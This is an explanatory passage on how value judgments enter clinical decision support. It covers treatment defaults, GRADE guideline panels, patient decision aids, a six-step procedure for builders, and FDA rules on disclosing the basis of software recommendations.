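Asking patients about their preferences takes time. Suppose that, as in the earlier example of prescription records, 80 patients in 100 do better with drug A and 20 with drug B, and that a doctor needs ten minutes to find out which drug suits a patient. If the hospital gives everyone drug A by default, 80 patients get the right drug. For each of the other 20, switching to drug B is worth as much as a cut of 3.5 percentage points in the risk of hearing loss. The doctor has to talk to five patients on average, for 50 minutes in all, to find one who should switch. Many hospitals would consider that benefit worth 50 minutes, but few would spend that long to match a patient with the right cough syrup.

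Unstable answers are another reason to use a default. A patient might put the utility of a long hospital stay at 60 on Monday and 75 on Thursday, on either side of the break-even value of 67. This does little harm, because the two drugs are almost equally good for a patient that close to break-even. A badly worded question can do more damage. If the wording leads the music lover to say 60 instead of 90, she gets drug A and loses 3.5 points, and it may mislead hundreds of other patients in the same direction.

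Some outcomes affect people whose preferences the system doesn't collect. A patient may not care about resistant infections in strangers, and a system that used only this patient's preferences would give those infections no weight. A hospital can reasonably set one weight for those infections and apply it to every patient.

Fairness between patients can also require a common standard. If two patients need the last bed in intensive care, a system can't give it to whoever reports the larger loss of utility, because each patient's scale has its own end points, and 40 points may be a greater or lesser harm for one than for the other. Doing so would also reward exaggeration. Even where patients don't compete, a long questionnaire favours those who read easily and speak the doctor's language. A default at least gives patients who struggle with it the treatment that the hospital considers best for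 most people.

A value-flexible system also needs defaults for patients who have no preference or would rather not say. The most common preference isn't always the best default. If 55 patients in 100 do better with drug A and 45 with drug B, the 45 lose a total of 157.5 points when everyone gets A, while the 55 lose only 137.5 when everyone gets B. The minority's preference is therefore the better default if a point counts equally for every patient. This assumption is a value judgment, since it treats hearing loss as equally bad for the music lover and for the patient who hates hospitals.

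Patients and doctors could judge a default more easily if they knew whose choices it resembled. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a proposed label called Values In the Model. Testers would give an AI tool a set of cases in which values affect the answer, and the label would report how the tool responded. It might show that a model's recommendations usually match what most insurers would choose but not what most patients would choose. A hospital could use the label to choose between products, but a patient would still need to know whether her own preferences matched the majority's.

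### How guideline panels handle values

The panels that write clinical guidelines choose defaults for thousands of patients they will never meet. Many use a method called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), and seven articles in the *BMJ* set out its essentials in 2025. *Core GRADE 1* requires a panel to define its question by specifying the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes before it looks at the evidence.

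In GRADE, the panel rates how certain the evidence is and decides separately how strong its recommendation should be, whereas MYCIN's certainty factors combined the two. According to *Core GRADE 7* (2025), the panel makes a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. When it takes the individual patient's point of view, its primary considerations are the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and patients' values and preferences. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity are secondary, and matter most from the point of view of a whole population. This resembles the division in the four-drug example between what patients may judge for themselves and what the insurer and the public care about.

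The two ratings are separate but related. According to the article's summary points, which the health information network HIFA circulated, high or moderate certainty typically goes with a strong recommendation, while low certainty goes with a conditional one. In the two-drug example, a panel could know every probability exactly and still have good reason to make only a conditional recommendation, because patients differ so much in how they feel about hospitals.

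According to the summary, panels should also consider how much patients' preferences vary. Researchers can measure this by describing the two drugs to patients and counting how many choose each. A strong recommendation looks reasonable if 97 in 100 choose drug A, but not if only 60 do. The panel has to choose a threshold between 60 and 97, because survey results don't determine it.

Value judgments can also affect the rating of certainty. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Core GRADE 2* how users choose which claim the rating applies to. A panel may be sure that a drug shortens an illness but unsure that it does so by enough to be worth taking. If trials put the benefit between half a day and three days, they provide good evidence of some benefit but poor evidence of a benefit of at least two days. Someone had to decide that two days was the amount that mattered.

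GRADE's use of the word "conditional" can mislead. Under GRADE, "we suggest drug B" is a conditional recommendation, even though patients can't tell from it whether they are among those who should choose differently. A panel can make this clear by stating the relevant preference: "We suggest drug B for patients who would accept a 15 in 100 chance of a long hospital stay to avoid a 5 in 100 chance of hearing loss."

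Panels that share most of their evidence sometimes disagree. In 2015 the American Cancer Society recommended that women at average risk start having yearly mammograms at 45. A few months later the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel of experts, recommended a mammogram every two years from 50. Both relied largely on the same trials and accepted that screening women in their forties prevents some deaths and causes many false alarms. The task force showed readers that its advice depended on how it weighed benefits against harms by adding that women who placed a higher value on the benefits than on the harms might choose to start in their forties.

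Values explain only part of the disagreement. The society compared women in five-year age groups and found that those aged 45 to 49 were more like women in their early fifties than like women of 40, a pattern that doesn't show up in ten-year groups. New evidence can also change a panel's recommendation when its values stay the same. In 2024 the task force lowered its starting age to 40, after breast cancer had become more common among women in their forties.

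### Does asking patients help?

A *decision aid* is a leaflet, video or program that describes a patient's options and their likely outcomes, and often helps the patient work out which outcomes matter most. *The Meaning of Screening*, a paper on an educational game about prenatal testing, summarizes the 2024 update of a review by Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of medical trials. The update covered 209 randomized trials, with over 107,000 participants, that compared patients who used a decision aid with patients who didn't.

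Decision aids raised patients' scores on knowledge tests by 12 points out of 100 and made them nearly twice as likely to judge their risks accurately. The review found no evidence that the aids made patients more anxious or led them to regret their decisions. It also noted better communication between patients and doctors.

These results mostly concern beliefs, but more accurate beliefs can be enough to change a choice. The third patient in the earlier example overestimated her risk of hearing loss. A decision aid that corrected this mistake would have led her to the right drug without changing her preferences.

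Patients who used decision aids were also more likely to make choices that matched their values, if the aid included an exercise for clarifying those values. This supports asking patients directly instead of just giving them facts. But the result is harder to interpret than the one on knowledge, because researchers can't score a match with values against a list of correct answers. They have to compare the patient's choice with what the same patient says matters. Someone who has already decided on surgery may then say that being free of pain matters most, and the choice will match the stated value whether or not the aid helped.

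The trials are therefore good evidence that patients can learn the relevant facts and cope with responsibility for a decision. They don't show that patients' answers are precise enough to use as utilities, but few systems need that precision. It's often enough to know whether a patient's utility is above or below a break-even value.

### A procedure for builders

A builder can apply these ideas in six steps, each of which guards against a particular failure. The example is the four drugs, and it begins with the outcomes that affect the patient.

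1. List the outcomes, and ask patients as well as doctors what is missing. This has to happen before anyone collects data. Otherwise the researchers may record only deaths and cures, and nobody will be able to tell the music lover how many people lost some hearing.

2. Store each probability and each utility separately, with its source. One entry might read "hearing loss with drug A: 5%, from a trial of 400 patients", and another "long hospital stay: a loss of 50 points, from the specialist". An engineer can then see which numbers a new trial should change, which was impossible with the .8 in the tetracycline rule. Anyone reading the second entry can also see that the system is using the specialist's preferences in place of the patient's.

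3. Work out which preferences could change the recommendation, and ask only about those. If a long stay costs the patient $s$ points, the expected losses are 5 for drug A, $0.15s$ for B, $6 + 0.02s$ for C and $1 + 0.14s$ for D. Drug C is always worse than A. Drug D is worse than B unless $s$ is above 100, and in that case A is better than both. The system therefore needs to know only whether $s$ is above or below about 33. This step prevents long questionnaires that tire patients, and also short ones that leave out the one question on which the choice depends.

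4. State the recommendation conditionally. "If you would rather spend three more weeks in hospital than run a 1 in 3 risk of losing some hearing, take drug B. Otherwise take drug A." A doctor who sees only "take drug B" may mistake it for a finding about the infection.

5. Show the break-even value next to the patient's own answer. A patient whose $s$ is 10 is far below 33 and can stop worrying about the exact figure. One whose $s$ is 30 gets the same recommendation, but should know that a small change of mind would reverse it and that little depends on the choice. Without this step, a near tie looks just as certain as a clear case.

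6. Run the case again with another person's preferences and leave everything else alone. With the specialist's 50 points, the recommendation should change from B to A while the reported risks stay the same. If the system still recommends B, someone's preference is probably fixed in a part of the program that the builder has overlooked. If the reported risk of hearing loss changes, a value judgment has found its way into the evidence.

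In the sixth step, the builder should choose a second person whose preferences are on the other side of a break-even value. Even a system that works perfectly will give the same answer for $s = 10$ and $s = 20$. Pathfinder's evaluation had this weakness because its two tables of utilities were too similar.

A hospital that also wants to count resistant infections can add them as an outcome with a stated weight. The music lover's best drug changes from B to D when each later infection counts for more than 30 points. The system can show her both results, so she knows which drug she would choose for herself and what the hospital is asking her to do for others.

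Builders can use the same procedure with a language model. The model could explain the outcomes and ask the question, while a few lines of ordinary code store the numbers and compare the drugs. Rewording the prompt might still affect the patient's answer, but it couldn't change how much weight the comparison gives it.

### What do US rules require developers to disclose?

In the United States, the way a program presents its recommendations helps to determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, excluded some decision support from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, list the four conditions that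 the software has to meet:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

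A list of treatments can meet the third condition, even if the software ranks them by priority, but a single specific instruction can't. In its 2022 guidance the agency said that software offering one selected solution instead of a list was a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out that this language is missing from the 2026 version. The agency still holds that a specific instruction fails the third condition, but it now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions.

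One example of such software in FDA (2026) closely resembles MYCIN. The program recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. None of these inputs is a preference. Another example, a program that drafts treatment plans for people with cognitive impairment, includes the patient's preferences among its inputs.

The new policy depends on what "clinically appropriate" means. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), notes that the FDA doesn't define how developers should judge this. If every other drug would fail to cure the infection, the evidence leaves one option for anyone who wants a cure. But a developer might decide that a 1 in 20 risk of hearing loss makes drug A inappropriate, leaving only drug B. The patient who hates hospitals would accept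 the same facts but disagree with that decision.

FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by disclosing, in plain language, the software's purpose and intended users, the medical information it needs, how they developed and tested it, and what is unknown about the particular patient. These disclosures would help a doctor judge the evidence, but a developer could make all of them without stating which outcomes the software favours or by how much.

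FDA comes closest to this in an example about a ranked list of cancer drugs, where the doctor receives the "basis of the prioritization" along with the relevant studies and warnings. A developer could perhaps satisfy this by explaining that the list puts the drugs with the longest survival first. That would help a patient who cares more about avoiding nausea, but it wouldn't tell her how much survival she would give up by choosing the second drug, or at what point the order should change.

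In another example, a program ranks treatments for depression, and FDA considers it a device because the doctor can't properly review the basis for the ranking. The program doesn't give the doctor the full study reports, the studies that best match the patient, or considerations such as the warnings on the drugs' labels. Even if the developer supplied all of these, the program could rank a drug first because it relieves depression slightly more often, and give little importance to the weight gain or loss of libido that makes some patients stop taking it. A careful doctor might work out this tradeoff from the studies and warnings, but FDA doesn't ask the developer to state it.

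The FDA worries about *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. It considers this danger greater in emergencies, so it doesn't accept that software for urgent decisions meets the fourth condition. It also treats software that makes recommendations directly to patients as a device. The guidance interprets a binding law but isn't itself binding.

Separate federal rules cover certified health record systems. Developers who supply predictive tools with these systems currently have to provide detailed information about the tools, which officials call an AI "model card". Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) reports that the government has proposed revising this requirement. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the responsible office's account of the proposal, confirms that it would remove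 the model cards entirely. The office aims to reduce costs for developers and health providers. If the proposal takes effect, a hospital that wants to know what a tool predicts, or whose preferences it uses, may have to ask for this information in its contract with the developer.

The rules for language models are less settled. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.
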